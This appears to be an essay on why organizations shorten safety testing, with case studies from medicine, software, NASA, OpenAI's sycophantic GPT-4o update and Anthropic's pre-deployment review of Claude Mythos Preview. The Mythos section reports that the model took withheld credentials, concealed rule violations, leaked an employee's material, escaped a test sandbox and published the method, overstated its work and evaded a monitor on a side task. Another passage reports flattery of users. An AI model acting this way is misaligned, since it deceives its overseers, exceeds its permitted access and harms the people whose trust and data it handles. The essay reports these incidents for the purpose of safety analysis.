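The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update, HH, can't explain most of these cases, because it was in use for only a few days and the reporters describe harm throughout the spring and summer. The reporters also had no comparison group, and some of these people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT. Still, the cases weaken the argument that the rollback solved the problem. The rollback removed the most conspicuous version within days but left a milder form of the same fault in place for months.

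OpenAI was also still strongly interested in the measure that had favoured HH. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

More may yet come out about how HH was approved. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with them. On 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press, eight states sued the company, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions.

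## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview: a 24-hour review before internal use

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update shortly before releasing it to the public. A developer's own staff usually start using a new model earlier than that, and in February 2026 Anthropic tried testing Claude Mythos Preview before its staff used it. Anthropic completed the 24-hour review it had planned and found no reason to hold the model back. Six weeks later, it acknowledged that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour.

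### Why test a model before staff use it

Anthropic's programmers and researchers use new Claude models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, running commands and editing files. The agents work on the systems where the company writes its software and trains its next models, so a model that misbehaves can destroy employees' work or expose confidential material. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also considers worse possibilities, such as a model that skews safety research, tampers with its successors' training data or copies itself out of the company's control. Tests before a public release come too late to prevent harm during earlier internal use.

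Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily that August. It appeared to be more powerful than the company's best released model, but the company had no plans to release it. If a model is never released, a safety test scheduled for just before release never happens.

Until 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a snapshot of a model as soon as it had done well enough in tests during training. The company changed this for Claude Mythos Preview because those tests showed an unusually large jump in ability. It worried that a misaligned model might work against the company from inside its own systems.

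### The 24 hours

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes the review. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the internal tools in which staff run agents. Meanwhile, employees from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works.)

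In one assessment, another AI model put Mythos Preview through simulated situations and looked for bad behaviour. The team repeated this while suppressing the internal signals the model uses to recognise a test. They also gave it a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, and checked whether it could evade monitoring or was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to steal encryption keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

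The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which Anthropic's research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Anthropic called the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check" and did not say which results would have meant "no-go".

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing misaligned goals of its own, and the model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor flagging it. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. The team recommended going ahead with internal use, and the model became available to staff on 24 February.

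### What happened next

In testing and early use, Mythos Preview seemed more reliable and better aligned than any earlier Claude model, so staff used it widely and often gave it more access and less human supervision than its predecessors.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. In some, the model obtained login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld from it. In a few, it broke a rule and tried to hide the violation. It posted one employee's internal material on a public website against their wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also shut down similar ones that colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful. When asked during a test to break out of an isolated computer, it succeeded and then published details of its method online without being told to.

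Nearly all of these incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions. Anthropic changed the training in response and considers the final version much improved. It concluded that the model had been taking reckless shortcuts to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. If so, the review's finding about coherent goals was correct. But the most concerning behaviours "were not caught by this window", and Anthropic found them only by monitoring how staff used the model. It wrote that when it first deployed the early versions, it had not known how risky they were.

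Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Suppose an old model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 unsupervised tasks, and staff give it 100 such tasks a month. A new model makes one once in 5,000 tasks, so staff trust it with 1,000 a month. The expected number of serious mistakes doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 a month, although the new model is five times as reliable.

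Anthropic ran the review for the full 24 hours it had planned, so the protocol did not erode. Staff relaxed their supervision afterwards because they felt reassured. The review was only one source of their confidence, since Anthropic also credits its other tests and staff's early experience with the model. But if the model had failed the review, staff could not have run it as an agent in their usual tools.

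### What one day could detect

Anthropic published upper limits on how often several kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the internal use it monitored. The table applies the rule of three to these limits. The system card gives no sample size for the review, so the last column assumes a sample of 10,000.

| Behaviour | Published rate | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 samples |
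|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | Below 1 in 10,000 | More than 30,000 | Under 63% |
| Breaking a rule and concealing it | Below 1 in 100,000 | More than 300,000 | Under 10% |
| Clear dishonesty | Below 1 in 500,000 | More than 1.5 million | Under 2% |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Below 1 in 500,000 | More than 1.5 million | Under 2% |

Even the whole alignment assessment, of which the review was a small part, produced only "tens or hundreds of thousands" of targeted test transcripts.

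The calculation is rough because Anthropic counted some behaviours per response and others per interaction, and its rates are averages over ordinary work, much of it presumably routine. Testers can do better than these averages suggest by putting a model in situations that tempt it. During training, where tasks were often hard and access limited, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 1 in 2,000 episodes and gained more access than it was supposed to have in about 1 in 500. About 6,000 samples would be enough to see the first behaviour and about 1,500 to see the second, which a team could perhaps manage in a day. Anthropic had noticed some related behaviour in training and was concerned, but it could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real use.

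The number of incidents also suggests that one day was too short. Suppose there were 36 in the six weeks between 24 February and the publication of the system card, or fewer than one a day. Even a full day of use by the whole company would then have had about a 42% chance of passing without an incident. The chance was probably higher in the review, because only a small group had access.

### Why the team missed it

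Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough on long tasks in which it works by itself. It gave three reasons:

- The AI model that conducts the simulated tests struggles to fake a very long session convincingly, and the worst behaviour is so rare that the team would have needed many such sessions.
- Limiting access to a few people protected the company, but those people could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model.
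- With only 24 hours, testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

More time would have helped with the last problem and partly helped with the first. But a month of short simulated conversations could still miss behaviour that appears only in long sessions, just as a thousand short tests could miss the Boeing 787's power fault.

The second problem is harder because the most realistic way to test how a model behaves in internal use is to let staff use it. Anthropic found the incidents this way, so a longer block might only have delayed the discovery. That is a good reason to give staff access, but it gives little reason to reduce supervision at the same time. Anthropic could have let all staff use the model while restricting what it could do unsupervised until the model had a record on long tasks.

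Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and promised to "repeat it for future models". It planned to rehearse the tests on earlier snapshots and to run more of them inside the tools that staff use.

### Whether Anthropic repeated the review

The next two system cards for models of this class leave it unclear whether Anthropic kept its promise. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, and *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, list no section on a review before internal use. The company may have repeated the review as a routine step without giving it a separate section, but the contents pages do not show whether it did or whether any second review lasted longer than a day.

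The two cards do cover how the models behaved once people were using them. Pilot users of early versions of Mythos 5 complained more about the model violating explicit instructions than users of later versions did. Monitoring found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, about as often as Mythos Preview did. By September, Anthropic was seeing fewer reckless actions, which it attributed partly to better alignment and partly to stronger controls on what its agents could destroy.

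### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes an overall estimate of the risk that misaligned actions by its models will lead to catastrophic harm. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview. The rating was still very low in June, and Anthropic raised it to low in August 2026.

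The reason was a set of incidents during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July and 4 August. According to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. If those figures are right, there was about one incident per 47,000 runs.

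Anthropic wrote in September that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it had raised the estimate because it was less certain. Raising it makes sense because the case for "very low" depended partly on monitoring that had found nothing worse than reckless shortcuts. That finding is reassuring only if someone would have noticed worse behaviour, and here nobody had noticed for some time.

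Anthropic suspended its internal cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had also extended its monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use. Monitoring had therefore not covered all such use before, so the incident rates published in April may have left out some incidents.

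### The written rules on testing

The 24-hour review was a new step in Anthropic's internal process. The company's main public commitments on testing are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework it first published in September 2023.

That version required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required them every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without more large-scale training. The compute rule required about half as many rounds of tests as the framework OpenAI published that December.

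In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that less frequent tests could be more thorough. It also reported how well it had followed the first version. It had completed one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to some provisional tests. In some tests, standard techniques might have slightly improved the models' performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests.

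The three-day delay probably did no harm. But Anthropic could identify and report it only because the policy specified a number of months instead of just requiring testing "regularly".

Version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, changed what the tests were for. Earlier versions required Anthropic to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level", so the company looked for tests that could rule a dangerous ability in or out. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, but it now puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk. It publishes these judgments in Risk Reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the assessment.

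The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos Preview that month. The policy requires a report to cover a model in internal use only if Anthropic determines that the model could add significant risk beyond that of the public models.

### Tests that no longer discriminate

Anthropic relies more on judgment partly because its models have saturated many of its tests, meaning they score so close to the maximum that the tests can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking puzzles Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public test, on each of ten attempts. By June Anthropic had stopped running Cybench on its new models. In September it also left out its automated tests of AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many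 of them.

Saturation is a particular problem for pass-or-fail rules. Suppose a developer reasons that nobody could build a certain weapon without first passing an easier test. As long as models fail that test, the developer can rule out the danger. A model that passes may still be harmless, because the test is easier than the real task, but the developer has lost the safety evidence that was easiest to get. It then has to treat the model as dangerous, write a harder test or find other evidence.

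Anthropic mostly used other evidence to assess automated AI research. The threshold is an AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The evidence included trends in test scores, which Anthropic called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

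Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3, tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days and ran a few tests, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

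Anthropic has built a harder test called CoBench, in which a model gets the company's records as they stood at a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic could use a figure like 85% as a fixed threshold, but it treats the result as one piece of evidence among several.

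### Whether judgment is easier to bend

Critics worry that a company can adjust a judgment to fit the decision it already wants to make. Thresholds can change too, as Anthropic's did for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups develop them. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did, because they made such groups more productive in general. It said that this was not the danger the rule was meant to address and that it would probably revise the wording. By August, a model met the threshold only if it could substitute for scarce human experts.

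Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable, since a good search engine also makes people more productive. But Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, or they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they change them too easily, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He now expects developers to rewrite or find a way around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses.

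He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Companies that use judgment can err on the side of caution. In August, Anthropic raised its risk estimate although it thought its own arguments supported a lower one, a step that a pass-or-fail rule would not have required.

Outsiders can check a company's judgment if it shows them its evidence. METR used unpublished material from Anthropic to review the automated research section of the February report, which rated the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models as very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published on 8 May, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. By 8 May, Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for ten weeks.

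## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. For the Covid vaccines, the stated reason is the FDA's reason for waiting, since nobody shortened the wait.

| Case | Fixed in advance | Early signal | What changed | Who decided | Stated reason | What the test missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xigris, 2000 | 2,280 patients, two interim looks, a strict boundary | Fewer deaths on the drug | Trial stopped at 1,690 patients, as the plan allowed | Lilly, on its monitoring board's advice | Result had passed the boundary | A later trial found no benefit |
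| Celecoxib, 2000 | Up to 65 weeks' treatment, 45 ulcer complications | Fewer complications in the first six months | Paper left out the later ulcer results | Searle and the paper's authors | Too many high-risk patients had dropped out | Most of the advantage on the main outcome disappeared |
| Covid vaccines, 2020 | Looks at set numbers of cases, two months' median follow-up | Efficacy above 90% | Pfizer dropped the earliest look | Pfizer and the FDA | Vaccine harms usually begin within six weeks | Rare heart inflammation, fading protection |
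| Windows 10, 2018 | A series of previews with no minimum times | Good figures for the previous version | Microsoft skipped the last preview | Microsoft, nobody named | An earlier preview had helped find serious bugs | Deleted files |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A stress test for each new type of rule | Four earlier rules had worked | Nothing | Standard procedure, nobody named | Past test and past releases | A crash when a rule used the 21st field |
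| OpenAI's release tests, 2023–2026 | A list of tests with no minimum times | Earlier models had seemed safe | Months became days, and older results stood in for new ones | Company leaders | Automation is faster, and old results still applied | No known catastrophe |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Automated tests, expert trials, an A/B test | Users liked it | Nothing, but OpenAI overruled its experts' doubts | OpenAI, nobody named | Good A/B results | Flattery of users |
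| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A 24-hour review before staff use | No sign of hidden goals | Nothing, but staff later relaxed supervision | Anthropic's research leaders | Review found no reason to wait | Reckless acts on long tasks |

Only the celecoxib trial, Windows 10 and OpenAI's release tests involve erosion, and the Windows 10 case is debatable because Microsoft's last preview was more a custom than a commitment. The other organizations kept to their plans or broke no known rule, but most still missed something serious, so following a weak plan can do as much damage as breaking a plan.

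In most of the cases, the reassuring result came from a test that was unlikely to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike's earlier rules never used the 21st field, and the good figures for Windows described a version without the faulty code. Users who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery gave it a thumbs-up. Xigris is an exception because PROWESS counted deaths, the outcome doctors most wanted to know about, and the drug's advantage was probably luck.

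Often someone already had evidence that contradicted the reassuring results. Searle had the results of the whole trial, Windows testers had reported deleted files, and OpenAI's experts thought the new model felt off. In these cases, taking the existing evidence seriously might have helped more than further testing. CrowdStrike is the clearest exception, since there is no sign that anyone there knew about the mismatch before computers crashed.

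In six of the cases, the organization that wanted to release the product or paper also judged whether the evidence was good enough. The exceptions are Xigris and the Covid vaccines, where independent committees and the FDA also judged the evidence. The vaccines worked and Xigris apparently didn't. Independent judges can resist wishful thinking, but a lucky result can still mislead them.

### Good news or a deadline

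The two main explanations for why organizations cut tests short are reassurance and deadline pressure. Reassured people think the early results make the rest of the test unnecessary. People under deadline pressure need to release the product and would cut the test after almost any result short of a disaster.

A deadline best explains why OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week in 2024, while its release of the GPT-4o update in 2025 is best explained by reassuring early results.

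Good early results and political pressure do not always shorten a test, even when they occur together. The Covid vaccines had excellent early results and a president who wanted them before an election, but the waiting period was not shortened.

The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, favours the deadline explanation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it reports that commitments consistently seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. But a company about to ship a model usually also believes it is safe, so this pattern fits both explanations.

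Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, list production pressure and false assurance from past success as separate mechanisms that reinforce each other. Under pressure, whoever wants to wait has to justify the delay, and each release without a disaster makes delay harder to justify. This combined explanation is more plausible than either alone, because a deadline gives a team a motive to stop testing and a good early result gives it a reason it can state in public.

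Dated records would help show whether reassurance or deadlines are the main cause of cuts to testing. If reassurance is, cuts should follow good results and become rarer after mixed ones, even when the deadline is the same. If deadlines are, cuts should often come before any results, and tests should get longer again when a launch is delayed for an unrelated reason.

Blinded trials offer another comparison. Their sponsors can still face deadlines, but they can't be reassured by early results because they can't see which group is doing better. If unblinded sponsors shortened their trials more often than blinded sponsors with similar deadlines, the gap would be a rough measure of the effect of reassurance.

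### Experiments on near misses

The best experimental evidence for reassurance comes from research on near misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to read about a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rate the manager. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

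In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about an earlier near miss were more likely to choose the riskier one. This could be sensible, since surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small, so Dillon and Tinsley examined whether participants were simply lowering their estimates of the risk. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable. For example, someone might still put the chance of failure at 10% but no longer worry about it.

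A related effect has held up in a large sample. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the decision-maker couldn't have known. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. Participants read about a doctor who decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, and rated the decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The risk of death was 8% for the operation that succeeded and only 2% for the one that failed, so participants rated the worse decision higher. In a later wave of the survey, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

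Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, ran four further studies and attributed the near-miss effect to people neglecting base rates, or how often such events end badly in general. Participants prompted to think concretely rated the manager behind a near miss more highly than those prompted to think abstractly. A team in the middle of a test is immersed in concrete details, which might make it more susceptible to the effect.

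Near misses do not always reassure people, however. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A reminder of how bad the outcome nearly was can make them more careful.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed:

- Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina, but researchers found no sign that this false alarm made people less willing to evacuate for the second, Fran.
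- *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agriculture students in Ireland, found that the 106 who had had a close call in the past year thought farm work more dangerous than other students did. They may simply have been doing more dangerous work.
- A study of US airlines found that they do learn from some close calls, though the researchers warned that near misses "may masquerade as success", according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*.

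AI agents may not share the human tendency. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a language model wrote itself a lesson after a task whose outcome depended on chance, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next task. When the worse of two tools had succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no additional effect on that choice. The paper cautions that this does not rule out harm.

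The experiments support one step of the reassurance explanation, that a lucky outcome can make people feel safer than the evidence justifies. They do not test whether a team with a written plan would then abandon it. Participants also knew how close the failure had been, whereas CrowdStrike apparently didn't know that only a wildcard had kept its four earlier rules from causing a crash.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

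The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how reassurance builds up over several years inside an organization. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold, but managers had overruled them.

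Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how Vaughan expected to find misconduct at NASA but learned from documents in the National Archives that it had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions. Engineers could examine the O-rings only after a flight. They found damage, made repairs such as adding heat-resistant putty, and saw the shuttle return safely the next time. After enough safe returns, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book.

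Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that engineers had found erosion on the main O-rings after 14 of the 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident, including 9 of the last 10. NASA classed the O-rings as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. This classification formally constrained launches, but managers waived the constraint each time. One of them said after the accident that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

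The safe flights were weak evidence. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are consistent with losing a shuttle on about one flight in eight. NASA could also learn little from them about a launch at 36°F (2°C), because the engineers had no adequate data below 53°F (12°C). Managers treated this gap as a weakness in the engineers' argument. A rule that required evidence of safety at the forecast temperature would have stopped the launch.

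NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem months before the accident. Sedlar and colleagues cite a count showing that engineers reported fewer anomalies before both disasters. The researchers who made the count thought it more likely that NASA had grown used to the faults than that engineers were fixing them.

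Vaughan's explanation includes pressure to keep to the schedule for the Challenger launch, which NASA had already delayed several times. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of her book, lists two further causes. Knowledge was scattered among groups that shared too little of it, and people minimized or explained away unwelcome test results.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found the book mostly persuasive but thought Vaughan had cleared the managers too easily. People can follow every rule and still use the rules as cover, so evidence that NASA followed its procedures doesn't prove that its managers acted in good faith. Vaughan also seemed to have had limited access to events inside Morton Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried before the accident than the records show. Meiksins also thought Vaughan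 could have made more of the possibility that a contractor might hesitate to give its customer bad news.

The disagreement affects whether punishment would deter such deviations. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argued that punishment does little to deter people when a deviation has come to seem normal, because they do not think they are doing anything wrong. If Meiksins is right that some people may have known better, the threat of punishment could still have influenced them.

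Later research does little to settle how common the process is. The review by Sedlar and colleagues covers 33 mostly conceptual papers from high-risk industries. It identifies production pressure and a lack of bad consequences as themes but does not measure how much each contributes. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined. That claim is too strong because the reviewers searched for papers that already used the concept, so they would not have found industries where it didn't apply.

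### When good news justifies stopping

People may also stop testing early for reasons other than overconfidence. Testing takes time, and its purpose is to find faults. Each clean week makes it less likely that a fault exists, so another week of testing is less likely to find one and is worth less. Continuing only because the plan requires it can waste time that would have been better spent helping customers or patients.

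Suppose a product has a 10% chance of containing a serious defect. If the defect exists, each week of testing has a 20% chance of revealing it. The plan is to test for eight weeks. After n clean weeks, the chance that the defect is there is

0.1 × 0.8ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9)

Two clean weeks lower it from 10% to 6.6%, and eight lower it to 1.8%.

Whether testing is worthwhile depends on the harm of releasing the defect, which can be measured in weeks of delay. A harm of 200 weeks means that releasing the defect would be as bad as delaying a sound product by 200 weeks. The full test takes eight weeks and has an 8.3% chance of finding the defect, so it is worthwhile if the harm is more than 8 ÷ 0.083, or about 96 weeks. The table repeats the calculation for the time remaining after each run of clean weeks.

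| Clean weeks so far | Chance of a defect | Weeks left | Chance that they reveal it | They pay if the defect costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8 | 8.3% | 96 weeks |
| 2 | 6.6% | 6 | 4.9% | 122 weeks |
| 4 | 4.4% | 4 | 2.6% | 156 weeks |
| 6 | 2.8% | 2 | 1.0% | 196 weeks |
| 7 | 2.3% | 1 | 0.5% | 220 weeks |

The good news weakens the case for testing only slightly. If the defect means losing 500 weeks, the full eight-week test is worth about 42 weeks at the outset. After two clean weeks, the remaining six weeks of testing are worth about 24.

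The last row shows that the eighth week is worthwhile only if the defect would do more harm than losing about 220 weeks, so a team that had sensibly planned eight weeks must have judged the harm to be at least that great. At that level of harm, each of the six remaining weeks is still worthwhile. Two clean weeks were also 96% likely from the start, so the team should have expected them when it wrote the plan and has little reason to change its mind.

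Different assumptions can change the answer considerably. If the defect has an 80% chance of appearing each week, two clean weeks reduce the probability that it exists to 0.4%. The remaining six weeks are then worthwhile only if missing the defect would lose more than about 1,360 weeks, compared with 80 at the outset, so stopping is usually right. A fault like CrowdStrike's would appear at least this quickly if the test used the 21st field.

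The opposite happens with a slow defect. If it cannot appear before week five, and then has a 20% chance of appearing each week, the team learns nothing about it from two clean weeks. The break-even cost falls from 136 weeks to 102 because the team is now two weeks closer to when the defect could appear.

Early results can also show that delay does more harm than expected. If the product turns out to be twice as valuable as the team had thought, each week of delay loses twice as much, and a defect that was as bad as 200 weeks of delay is now only as bad as 100. Waiting the remaining six weeks would then no longer be worthwhile. This is the best argument for stopping a trial of a drug that seems to save lives, as the PROWESS board did. It applies much less to a Windows update that people can easily wait a month for.

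The starting estimate of the chance of a defect matters more than the early results. Lowering that estimate from 10% to 1% raises the delay a defect would have to cause for the full test to be worthwhile from about 96 weeks to 960. Two clean weeks raise that threshold by only about a quarter. A team that wants to stop because it now considers a defect very unlikely should check how much of that confidence came from the test and how much it had before the test began.

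### The cases nobody remembers

Most of the eight cases are well known because something went wrong. Few people would remember that Microsoft skipped the preview if no files had disappeared. Organizations probably cut many tests short without consequences and have little reason to publicize them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their disaster cases, which show how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure.

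Suppose companies make 1,000 releases. They cut testing short for 100, and 5 of those go badly. They finish testing for the other 900, and 18 of those go badly. The failure rate is 5% after shortened testing and 2% after full testing, so shortening looks harmful, but 95 of the 100 releases with shortened testing go well. Someone who collects only the five failures can't tell whether the failure rate after shortened testing is 5% or 50%.

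An unbiased sample would include every test plan from a group chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, such as all of a company's releases over five years. Researchers would record each plan's length, any changes and their dates, what the decision-makers had seen by then, and what happened after release. STOPIT-2 comes closer to this than the eight cases do, because it collected truncated trials whether or not later trials contradicted them. Such samples are possible in medicine because trials are registered before they begin. Software companies and AI developers have no comparable register of their release tests.

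Even a complete sample could mislead, because teams are more likely to shorten tests of products they have good reason to think are safe. Shortened tests might then be followed by fewer failures than full ones, even if every cut added some risk. A company could avoid this problem by choosing some of its shortened cases at random and finishing the planned tests after release. Any faults found in the remaining weeks of testing would be ones it had missed by stopping early.

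## Institutional designs that keep a test plan in force

Few companies would volunteer to finish a shortened test after release so that researchers could count the faults it missed. But people have been trying for decades to keep tests from being shortened, mostly in medicine and more recently in software. Their designs overlap, and each fails to prevent some kinds of erosion.

### Keeping early results from those who want release

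A data monitoring committee reviews a drug trial's interim results and keeps them from the people who want the drug approved. A typical committee has three to seven members, including doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. None of them should work for the sponsor or stand to gain from the result. Before the first look at the data, the members agree on a charter that sets out when they will meet, what they will see and which stopping boundaries apply. Each meeting usually starts with an open session, in which the sponsor can discuss recruitment and data quality. The sponsor's staff then leave, and the members read an independent statistician's closed report comparing the treatment groups. Afterwards they normally tell the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

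Reassuring early results can't weaken a test plan if nobody who could change the plan sees them. In 1987 Stephanie Green, Thomas Fleming and Judith O'Fallon compared cancer trials run by two American research networks. One network shared interim results with its investigators, and the other restricted them to a committee. In the network that shared results, enrolment declined more often, and some trials ended early without a clear answer. The networks may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

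A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows how releasing early results can damage a study. The FDA had let the drug's maker, Orexigen, use the first quarter of the data to show that Contrave did not greatly raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In that data, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. Orexigen was supposed to keep the figures confidential but made them public in March 2015 in connection with a patent. In the next quarter of the data, the results went the other way, with 55 events on the drug and 43 on placebo. The trial ended early after the disclosure, so it never fully established how Contrave affects cardiovascular risk.

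A committee can't make up for a weak plan or recognise a lucky result, as the Xigris trial showed. It also has little control over what the sponsor publishes. The celecoxib trial had a monitoring board, and its members co-wrote the paper that left out the later ulcer results.

### Writing the permitted shortcuts in advance

An adaptive trial's protocol sets rules in advance for any changes made during the trial. Before it starts, statisticians simulate the trial thousands of times under these rules, including cases in which the treatment is useless, and adjust the thresholds until false positives are rare enough. They can't do this for a change that somebody thinks of midway, because nobody knows what that person would have done with different data.

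Such a trial can be fast. Britain's RECOVERY trial compared several Covid treatments in hospital patients under a protocol that let the investigators add and drop treatments. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and less than 100 days later the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

A stopping rule set in advance may rest on a wrong assumption. Biogen ran two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and planned to stop both if a midway analysis suggested that they would fail. The analysis assumed that the drug would do about equally well in both trials. Biogen stopped them in March 2019, and when the remaining data came in, a high dose seemed to slow the disease in one trial but not in the other. Continuing both trials to their planned end might have shown which result to believe.

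Some shortcuts postpone evidence instead of reducing it. Since 1992 the FDA has approved certain drugs for serious diseases on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, if the company promises to show later that patients benefit. In a 2024 study of 46 such approvals for cancer drugs, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff found that companies had confirmed a benefit in 20 cases after more than five years. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the follow-up trial quickly. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that this trial be under way before approval. The same problem would arise if an AI developer released a model and promised to finish testing it afterwards.

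### Public registration

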